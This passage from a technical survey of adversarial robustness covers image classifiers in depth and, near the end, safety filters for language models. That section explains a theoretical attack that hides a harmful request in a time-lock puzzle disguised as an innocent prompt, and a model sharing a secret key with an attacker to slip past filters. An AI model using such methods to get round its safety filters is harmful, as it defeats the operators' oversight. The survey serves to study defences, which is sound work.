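Rearranging the errors can't reduce the share of inputs that are close to one. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. By this theorem, among sets with the same probability, a set with a single flat boundary, like the one above, grows the least when every point within ε of it is added. Gathering the errors into a ball or scattering them in small pockets would put at least as many inputs within ε of an error. For any classifier with a 1% error rate, the share of such inputs is therefore at least Φ(−2.33 + ε).

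This result doesn't depend on n, but the typical length of an input does. Each number adds about 1 to the squared length, so the length is about √n, and a distance of 2.33 becomes smaller relative to that length as n grows.

| Input | Numbers in it | Typical length | 2.33 as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 1 | 1 | 233% |
| A short list | 100 | 10 | 23% |
| A 32-by-32 colour image | 3,072 | 55 | 4.2% |
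| A 224-by-224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 | 0.6% |

Greater accuracy helps surprisingly little. If the classifier errs on only one input in a million, half of all inputs are still within 4.75 of an error, which is only about twice the distance for a classifier that errs on one input in a hundred.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a short proof that extends the argument to any concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half the probability. In the bell-curve example, α(2.33) is about 1%. Suppose a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), and call an input safe if it is further than b from every error.

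1. If at least half of all inputs were safe, all but α(b) of inputs would lie within b of a safe one. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one error would lie within b of a safe input. That contradicts the definition of safe, so fewer than half of inputs are safe.
2. More than half of inputs therefore lie within b of an error. By the definition of α, all but α(b₂) of inputs lie within a further distance b₂ of those, and so within b + b₂ of an error.

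In the bell-curve example each step covers about 2.33, which gives the total of 4.65 for 99% of inputs.

### Theorems about imperfect classifiers

Many spaces are concentrated enough for this proof to be useful, including any space of lists whose items are independent, with distance measured by how many items an attacker changes. If the 150,528 numbers in an image were independent and a classifier had a 1% error rate, an attacker could make it misclassify half of all images by changing about 900 numbers in each, and 99% by changing about 1,180. The numbers in a real photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated.

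Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse completely. A classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 around it. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet the researchers found errors on the inner sphere by following the gradient along it from random starting points, and these errors were an average of 0.18 from where they started. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

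They proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the bell curve lies. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. Networks with quite different designs all came close to the largest distance possible for their error rates, so on this task the only way to make them much more robust was to make them more accurate.

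Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, generalised the result to any class of inputs that satisfies a geometric condition called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Bell curves and spheres satisfy it, as do smooth transformations of a bell curve. The condition involves a number σ, which is roughly the natural amount of noise in the class. If a classifier has error rate e on that class, its guarantee of fragility begins at a budget of

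σ√(2 ln(1/e)),

or about 3σ for a 1% error rate. At twice that budget, an attacker can leave it with an accuracy no greater than its original error rate.

### Wrong answers and changed answers

All three of these theorems need the classifier to make some errors to begin with. Fawzi and colleagues don't need this, because they count changes of label instead. They assume that a generator turns a list of d bell-curve numbers into an image, and that it is smooth, meaning that a change of a given size in the list changes the image by at most L times as much. Then for any classifier that gives no label to more than half of all images, the share of images that change label within a distance η is at least

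1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the generator has 10,000 dimensions and L is 1, a change of 2L is only about 2% of a typical image's length.

The theorem also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision withstands small changes to images, no smooth generator with very many dimensions can describe natural images.

But a change of label can be correct. If someone slowly redraws a 3 as an 8, a perfect classifier would change its answer at the right point. If the theorem applied to a perfect classifier, it would mean that most digits lie close to a real boundary between digits.

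*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions of an adversarial example that researchers use. The first requires the classifier to mislabel the altered input, the second requires its label to differ from the one it gave the original input, and the third requires its label to differ from the original's correct label. The three are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter the correct label. They differ for larger changes and for perfect classifiers, which never give a wrong label but still have to change labels somewhere in the input space.

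Shafahi and colleagues use the last of these definitions, so their theorem also covers perfect classifiers. They scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the set of all possible images a cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 means the class is spread evenly over all possible images. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half the cube, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of ε, with probability at least

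1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. In a 224-by-224 colour image, ε = 1 is an average change of about two thirds of one brightness level, which is too small to see.

| | Inputs | Classifiers covered | What most inputs have nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Any that makes some errors | An error |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Any that makes enough errors | An error |
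| Dohmatob | Classes that satisfy the transportation-cost inequality | Any that makes some errors | An error |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | Any, if no label covers over half the images | A different label |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes spread widely over a sphere or cube | Any, for a class whose label covers at most half the space | A label that is wrong for the original |

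### Classifiers that make no errors

The result for the two spheres depends on the error rate being above zero. A rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 never errs, and no change smaller than 0.15 can alter its answer. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network on unlimited data, it learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples on either sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a near-perfect robust classifier for the same task.

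With only a million training points, the same simple network reached an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ and still had adversarial examples. The network squares and weights 500 coordinates of the input, and 325 of its 500 weights were outside the range a perfect solution requires. The errors in these weights cancelled out for ordinary points, but an attacker could choose a point for which they added up.

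Image classifiers do make errors, so this condition of the theorems usually holds. But classifiers could be far more robust than they are without contradicting the theorems. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set containing 1% of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that was as far as possible from the rest. They found one at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Geometry alone would therefore allow a classifier with about the same error rate to be five times as robust.

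The gap is wider for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Fawzi and colleagues estimated from their theorem that, for a quarter of such images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length must be enough to change the label. The measured figure for a network trained on adversarial examples was 0.2%, 50 times smaller, so something other than the theorem must explain most of that network's fragility.

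### Where real images lie

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is strong only if U is small, and for photographs U is enormous. Most points in the cube of possible images look like television static, and photographs fill only a tiny part of it. If a class of 224-by-224 images filled a region with the volume of a cube half as wide, U would be at least 2 to the power 150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 182. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by only 130, so an attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace one photograph with another.

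Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much space real image classes take up by fitting a box around at least 30,000 images from each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had the volume of a cube with sides of 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. For classes this compact, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker can change pixel values by about half the range from black to white at 32 by 32, and by nearly the whole range at 96 by 96. Actual attacks typically needed changes of between 0.1% and 1% of the range.

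The boxes are probably too small, because most of the images were flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of a few hundred originals. But the boxes would need sides of about 0.9997 for the theorem to explain attacks that use 1% of the range, and no plausible correction would make a class of photographs fill that much of the space.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. They call such a class "concentrated", which is a different idea from concentration of measure. This condition isn't sufficient, since two concentrated classes could lie side by side, but a robust classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

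The theorems about imperfect classifiers can also apply to compact data. The spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are hollow, so the data occupy no volume, yet every classifier with a 1% error rate on them has errors close to most points. Those theorems depend on how the data are spread within their own region. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several attempts to estimate this spread for image datasets, which would give a limit on how robust any classifier with a given error rate could be.

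### Gaps between classes

Researchers can partly measure whether the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that images from different classes in four datasets were much further apart than the size of the perturbations attackers usually make. They also proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever there is such a gap.

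In a simplified version of the proof, images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the class containing the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same.

Measured gaps between classes can overstate the true gaps, because a dataset contains only a tiny sample of the possible images. The two spheres are 0.3 apart at their closest, but in 500 dimensions a random point on one is typically about 1.64 from a random point on the other, so an estimate from a sample would be several times too large. The four datasets are good evidence that image classes don't overlap much, but weaker evidence of exactly how large a perturbation a perfect classifier could withstand.

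The proof also uses the distance to every possible image in a class, which nobody knows. It shows that a robust classifier exists but provides no practical way to learn one.

### Distance and direction

The theorems are much less interesting unless a small distance means a small change in content. Euclidean distance matches human judgement only loosely. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel can produce a large distance without changing the scene, while closing the loops of a 3 to make an 8 could produce a much smaller one. Fawzi and colleagues note that their theorem limits the size of a perturbation, and that it is much harder to quantify whether people would notice it.

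The attacker must also be able to change the input in any direction. In the bell-curve example, a change of 2.33 is enough to cause an error on an input whose first number is 0, but only if the whole change goes into that number. That change is 0.6% of the input's length, which is about 388. Random noise as long as the input would cause an error only 1% of the time.

Restricting the attacker can therefore make a large difference. Suppose reaching the errors means shifting all 150,528 numbers equally, but the attacker can alter only 1% of them, as with a sticker on an object. The necessary change is then ten times as large, about 23 instead of 2.33, and is spread over far fewer numbers. Each of those must move by 0.6 standard deviations instead of 0.006, which is much easier to notice.

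*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) partly closes the gap between proving that an error exists and finding it. For inputs made of independent parts, it gives attacks that find nearby errors in polynomial time, so the computation needed grows as a fixed power of the input's size rather than exponentially. But these inputs are much simpler than photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues consider a classifier that can answer "I don't know". If it labelled only a small part of the cube of possible images, their theorem would no longer apply. But an attacker could then move genuine images into the unlabelled part, and the classifier would decline to label them instead of mislabelling them.

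*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* concludes that the question in its title is "an ill-posed one." Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured. The question can be answered once all three are specified, and the answer can be yes or no, but nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

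### Does higher resolution make attacks easier?

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether larger images are easier to attack, as they should be if concentration of measure were the main cause of adversarial examples. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling an image's width this way doubles both its Euclidean norm and the Euclidean change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the relative size of the change stays the same. Classifiers with ordinary training became more fragile on the larger images, while those trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted pattern closely.

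Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions. The photographs were much easier to attack, whichever kind of training the classifiers had. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a more realistic test in 2026, using photographs shrunk to four sizes. They trained 64 networks on each of three datasets, some with defences and some without. Attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as resolution rose. For one network trained on adversarial examples, the average change that fooled it on 90% of seed photographs fell from about 6.6 brightness levels at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.2 at 400 by 400. As one would expect from the bell-curve example, the total Euclidean change barely rose, from 2.9 to 3.2, although the larger images contained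 39 times as many numbers.

But higher resolution doesn't necessarily cause this fragility. A classifier could shrink each 256-by-256 image to 64 by 64 by averaging blocks of pixels, then label the smaller image. Averaging never increases the typical change per pixel, so the classifier would be at least as robust per pixel as one given small images from the start. The networks in the study didn't learn this solution or anything as good. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of neural networks is mainly responsible.

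They also studied attackers who want one particular wrong label. In the bell-curve example, half of all inputs lie within 3.09 of a label that covers one input in a thousand, compared with 2.33 for a set that covers one in a hundred. Aiming for a particular label should therefore make the attack only a little harder. In their experiments, the extra change needed was small and shrank as resolution rose.

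*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that concentration in the data is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in practice. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to convolutional networks with random weights, and cites proofs that adversarial examples exist for some trained two-layer networks. These results concern particular kinds of network, so they don't rule out a robust classifier of another kind.

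### Robustness against accuracy

Another argument is that a classifier may have to give up accuracy on ordinary inputs to become robust. Dohmatob recounts an example that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues published in 2018. Each input has a correct label of +1 or −1 and contains one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is also +1 or −1, and it matches the label 70% of the time. Each weak clue is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted by a tiny amount η towards the correct label.

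Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03. The sign of any one weak clue matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is nearly always right. An attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes that average nearly always wrong.

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use the strong clue | 70% | 70% |
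| Average the weak clues | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that even a more sophisticated rule can't avoid the conflict. Any rule with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 7δ/3 under this attack. For example, a rule that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most about 2.3% of the time under attack.

The conflict arises because the attacker can forge most of the evidence perfectly. After the attacker shifts the weak clues of a +1 case, their distribution is identical to that in a genuine −1 case. Only the strong clue then distinguishes the two cases, and the total variation distance between them is 0.4. Every rule is therefore wrong at least 30% of the time on an even mixture of shifted +1 cases and genuine −1 cases. The rule that uses the strong clue has exactly this error rate.

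Accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the gap between classes is more than twice the attacker's budget. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) shows that the conflict can also fade when a few underlying factors generate inputs with many dimensions. As the number of factors falls relative to the number of dimensions, the most accurate possible classifier also becomes robust. In an illustration with generated images, the Euclidean change needed to fool that classifier was 7 with 100 factors, 11 with 10, and 22.6 with one.

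In practice, making networks more robust does lower their accuracy. In Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, training a network on adversarial examples made it about ten times as robust but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 3.9% to 16%. If the classes of photographs are as well separated as Yang and colleagues found, most of that loss comes from training methods or a shortage of data, and a better method could recover it.

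## Why a robust system can exist and still be hard to obtain

A wide enough gap between classes guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but somebody still has to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable to adversarial examples:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
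3. Finding one from limited data is possible in principle but takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right training method yet.

The existence theorems deal with the first. More photographs would solve the second and a better algorithm would solve the fourth, but neither would help with the third.

### Too little data

A training set of untampered inputs may not be enough to learn a robust classifier. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Each input is a string of bits whose first two bits always match, and the label equals one of those two bits. No number of examples can reveal which one. If an attacker flips either bit, the two possible labeling rules disagree, and the learner can only guess. Arak and Enquist's argument for hidden preferences starts from the same kind of ambiguity.

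Even when the data contain the answer, learning a robust classifier can take more data than learning an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes that each follow a bell curve. In an example with illustrative figures, each input is a list of 10,000 numbers. The averages of these numbers form a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s in one class, and the same pattern with the signs flipped in the other. Each number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 4. The learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all its examples and uses the result as its weights. The attacker may shift every number by 0.5.

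| Training examples | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one example, the noise in each weight is four times as large as the pattern. This noise mostly cancels out on an ordinary input but adds up under attack. Averaging more examples reduces it.

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the number of inputs, d, but slowly enough that one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly as √d, which is about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. They prove that no learning method can do much better.

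The result depends on the kind of data. When every input number is +1 or −1, a classifier can undo small shifts by rounding each number to the nearer of the two, and one example is again enough. The handwritten digits of MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network made it much easier to train robustly on them. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained on adversarial examples resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but only about half of those on new images. This gap suggests that the network had too few examples, although a poor training method could have the same effect.

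Two other results make the data obstacle look less serious. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's errors under attack into ordinary mistakes and answers that the attack changes. Checking whether an answer changes doesn't require the correct label, so most of the extra data can be unlabelled photographs, which are easy to collect.

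In the other result, from Bubeck and colleagues, a learner has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them robust, and tests each against attacks on the training examples. The chance that a bad candidate passes shrinks exponentially as examples are added, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The task of Schmidt and colleagues has about 2ᵈ candidates for d inputs, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But with 10,000 inputs, the learner would have to test about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so this method avoids the shortage of data but requires too much computing power.

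### Too much computation

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses cryptography to build tasks in which computation is the only obstacle to robustness. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can tell from a truly random string. Suppose a generator turns 500 bits into 1,000, and a classifier has to tell its outputs from random strings.

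At most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings are outputs, and they are so thinly spread that fewer than one random string in a billion lies within 100 bits of any output. A classifier could label a string as an output if it is within 50 bits of one. If an attacker flips up to 50 bits, every output stays within that distance and nearly every random string stays beyond it. This classifier is robust and almost perfect, and the total variation distance between the two classes is almost 1, but no efficient program can tell the classes apart noticeably better than by guessing.

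Nobody could use that classifier, so the paper also constructs a task with a classifier that is usable but hard to find. The task's generator relies on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly tell the generator's outputs from random strings, so a classifier with the primes built in would be fast. A learner that sees only examples cannot find such a classifier efficiently without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. In principle, a modest number of examples is enough to identify the primes, so the obstacle is computation rather than a lack of data.

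Finally, each input gets one extra number that reveals the label. The learner can then classify ordinary inputs just by reading that number, but an attacker can change it, which leaves the learner with the original problem. A task can therefore be easy to learn but practically impossible to learn robustly.

The paper only briefly explains how the fast classifier would cope with altered bits. But Gourdeau and colleagues later used the weaker assumption that some learning tasks are hard even without an attacker to prove that robust learning can be hard.

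These tasks are all artificial. They show that the third obstacle can occur, but there is little reason to think that telling cats from dogs involves anything like a hidden pair of primes.

### Too small a model

The list of four leaves out model size. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. The paper measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. If a model outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker must move an input by at least 1/L to bring its output to zero, so a smaller L means a more robust model.

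For n training examples with d dimensions and a model with p parameters, the law states that L must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

A model therefore needs about nd parameters to keep L small. A model with a hundredth as many parameters must be at least ten times as steep.

The proof is easiest to follow for random labels. By concentration of measure, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The chance that a given such function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

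The full theorem assumes noisy labels and a model that fits the training data more closely than the noise justifies. Stopping training early might therefore avoid the problem, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which it helped. The theorem also assumes concentrated data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop that assumption and get a weaker bound of √(n/p), without the factor of d.

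Bubeck and Sellke call their estimates for real images "highly speculative". Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and nobody knows how many. They use the law to estimate that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST, and in earlier experiments networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they estimate at least 10 to 100 billion, but the networks that researchers had trained to be robust had only 100 million to 1 billion.

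These figures are minimum model sizes, and a model that meets them may still be fragile. Adding training data, as the work on sample size recommends, also raises the minimum size.

### Training that prefers fragile solutions

In some tasks, a robust network is easy to write down but ordinary training finds a fragile one, which supports the fourth possibility. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer networks with inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network for this data has one neuron per training example, which responds only near that example. With 10,000 dimensions and inputs of length 100, this network withstands any change up to about 25 in length.

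Training by gradient descent instead favours networks that fit the data with small weights, and Vardi and colleagues prove that for such data those networks are fragile. When the number of examples is a fixed fraction of the input dimension d, the change needed to flip a fragile network's label stays about the same size as d grows, while the robust network's tolerance grows as √d.

The attacker can use the same change, or its reverse, on every training example. This change is a scaled sum of the training examples, with those from one class subtracted. Because it depends only on the data, it also works on every network of this type that such training might produce. This is one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models.

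The basic proof covers only training sets with fewer examples than dimensions, but in experiments the same change also fooled networks on most examples in much larger sets. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that a related mechanism occurs on another constructed task, where each neuron learns a blend of several useful features even though a network that kept them separate would be robust.

### Useful but fragile features

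Training may also produce fragile networks because fragile features help with ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. The weak clues in the example from Tsipras and colleagues were useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that real photographs contain such features too.

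Researchers slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They then replaced the correct labels with these wrong ones, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person, and trained a new network on it. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain, even though people can't see it.

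This is strong evidence that natural data contains useful but fragile features. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a system from using them, so better optimisation alone won't make it robust. The training has to penalise their use, which may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The evidence that fragile features account for all fragility is weaker. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the photographs to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 brightness levels, their network classified only 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. They found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile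 features.

Crawford and colleagues found adversarial examples that don't seem to use real features of the data. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A perturbation that changes a real feature should affect all five, but many small perturbations affected only the attacked network. The researchers also made adversarial examples designed to fool only that network. After a random crop, flip or similar alteration, it labelled about 86% of these correctly again, but kept the wrong label for about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples. Although larger perturbations mostly used real features, some fragility looks like an accident of one network's weights, and better training might remove it without giving up useful information.

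### Features that share neurons

Fragility may also come from how a network stores its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks that represent more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity. Because there are more features than neurons, these directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

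Ordinary inputs contain few features at a time, which keeps the interference between features small, but an attacker can add small amounts of many features at once. If 80 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target by 0.4. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the vulnerability of small networks to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

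Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. When the network had a separate dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When classes had to share dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the overlaps between classes predicted the direction of the attacks almost exactly. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks whose training data had forced them into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when the arrangement could vary.

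The evidence from photographs is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last stage of some image classifiers. When CIFAR-10's ten classes had to share two dimensions, the overlaps between classes correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Sharing dimensions is therefore enough to cause fragility, but it isn't the only cause.

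Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that training small networks on adversarial examples reduces superposition. In a larger network trained on photographs, they found only indirect signs of this and could not change superposition directly to test its effect on robustness. They point out that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a robust network must give up the extra features that superposition lets it represent. A network that needed all of those features would then have to be larger, as it would under Bubeck and Sellke's law, though for a different reason.

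### Filters that rewrite prompts

Engineers who can't make a model robust may add a defence from outside. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Each prompt x has a score f(x) for how harmful the model's response would be, and it is safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The filter replaces x with D(x). An ideal filter would have three properties:

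- **Continuity:** a small change to the prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten prompt.
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x whenever x is safe.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) is below τ for every x.

No filter can have all three if f is continuous, some prompts are safe and others score above τ, and the prompts form a connected space, meaning one that doesn't split into separate pieces. The proof is short when a continuous path leads from a safe prompt to an unsafe one:

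1. The score starts below τ and ends above it, so there is a first point z on the path where f(z) = τ.
2. Every prompt before z is safe, so the filter leaves it unchanged.
3. As x approaches z along the path, D(x) equals x and so also approaches z. Because D is continuous, D(z) = z.
4. Therefore f(D(z)) = τ, which is not below τ, and the filter is not complete.

This failure is very small. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, the score equals the number, and τ is 0.5. A filter that leaves numbers up to 0.5 unchanged and replaces any larger x with 1 − x is continuous and preserves every safe prompt. The only prompt it fails to make safe is 0.5, the threshold itself, so the failure is harmless if responses at the threshold are harmless.

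Bhatt and colleagues also prove that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold, but only if harm rises from z more steeply than the filter can reduce it. They tested this on a map of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, arranged by how indirect each request was and how much authority it claimed. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain harmful under a smooth filter that moved prompts almost sideways across the map. All three did, along with 65 others. But filters that could make prompts jump up to eight cells left no harmful cells. These filters only moved points on the map and did not rewrite any text.

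The theorem doesn't apply to those jumps, because they are discontinuous. It also doesn't cover refusal, retraining or redesigning the model, filtering its outputs, combining several defences, or asking a person to review prompts. A filter could replace every prompt at or above the threshold with one fixed harmless prompt and leave the rest unchanged. This filter is complete and preserves every safe prompt, although it treats nearly identical prompts on either side of the threshold very differently.

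Ordinary text is not a connected space either. A prompt is a finite string of symbols, and no continuous path leads from one prompt to another. The score can go from below τ to above it between two neighbouring prompts without ever equalling τ, so the first step of the proof fails.

Bhatt and colleagues first reply that a continuous function on a connected space can be fitted to any finite set of scored prompts, and that the theorem applies to this function. But the point z may then lie between real prompts, where no attacker can type it. Their second reply is a version of the theorem for finite sets. If a filter D is complete and preserves safe prompts, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. For any unsafe prompt u, D(u) is safe, so the filter leaves D(u) unchanged and maps both u and D(u) to D(u). This is hardly a defect, since any filter that refuses does the same, but an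 operator who wants a record of attacks has to log prompts before filtering them.

### Filters weaker than the model

The trilemma assumes that a filter can identify unsafe prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter that runs much faster than the model may be unable to do this. Operators usually want a fast filter because it has to check every prompt using little compute.

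The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. The steps must be done in order, so adding computers doesn't speed it up.

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises it as random bits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices as it goes, such as which word to use next. The attacker runs the same program with the disguised bits in place of random ones, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
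3. The model works out which choices produced the prompt, recovers the puzzle, opens it and follows the request.
4. A filter without time to open the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

For this filter the prompt is as good as an indistinguishable forgery, although a slower filter could expose it.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, because it has to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them. The theorem shows only that such models can exist, so the paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is too strong for ordinary models. The imbalance between model and filter is still realistic, because an attacker might write a request in a code that a large model can decode but a small filter can't.

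Any efficient filter can also fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But this result matters only if the model is working with the attacker. Output filters are similarly limited, because any model has a modified version whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. However, the proof uses a specially chosen standard of harm and modified model, so it doesn't show that ordinary kinds of harm are hard to detect.

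The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model, and how that person would ensure the filter itself was safe. An operator could use a second copy of the model to check prompts, at perhaps twice the cost, but a prompt that fools one copy would probably fool the other.

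## How robust trained systems are now

Engineers can also train the model itself to resist attacks instead of putting a filter around it. Researchers have done this longest with image classifiers, and have since tried it on programs that play Go and on AI agents.

### Image classifiers

In adversarial training, a classifier practises on attacks while it learns. Ordinary training looks for weights w that keep the cost J low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep J low even after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

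minimise over w the average of max J(w, x̂, y), with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label of the image x, and the maximum is over every altered image x̂ within the budget. Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with several small steps along the gradient. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times the usual computation.

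Researchers usually score the result with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three use the classifier's weights to compute gradients, and the fourth only queries the classifier. An image counts towards the score only if the classifier labels the original correctly and withstands all four attacks. The score therefore reflects the worst of the four results for each image, but the test isn't fully adaptive, because nobody redesigns the attacks for each new defence. The table gives the approximate best scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as of 2024.

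| | Budget per pixel value | Best ordinary classifiers, unaltered images | Robust classifier, unaltered images | Robust classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | over 99% | 94% | 74% |
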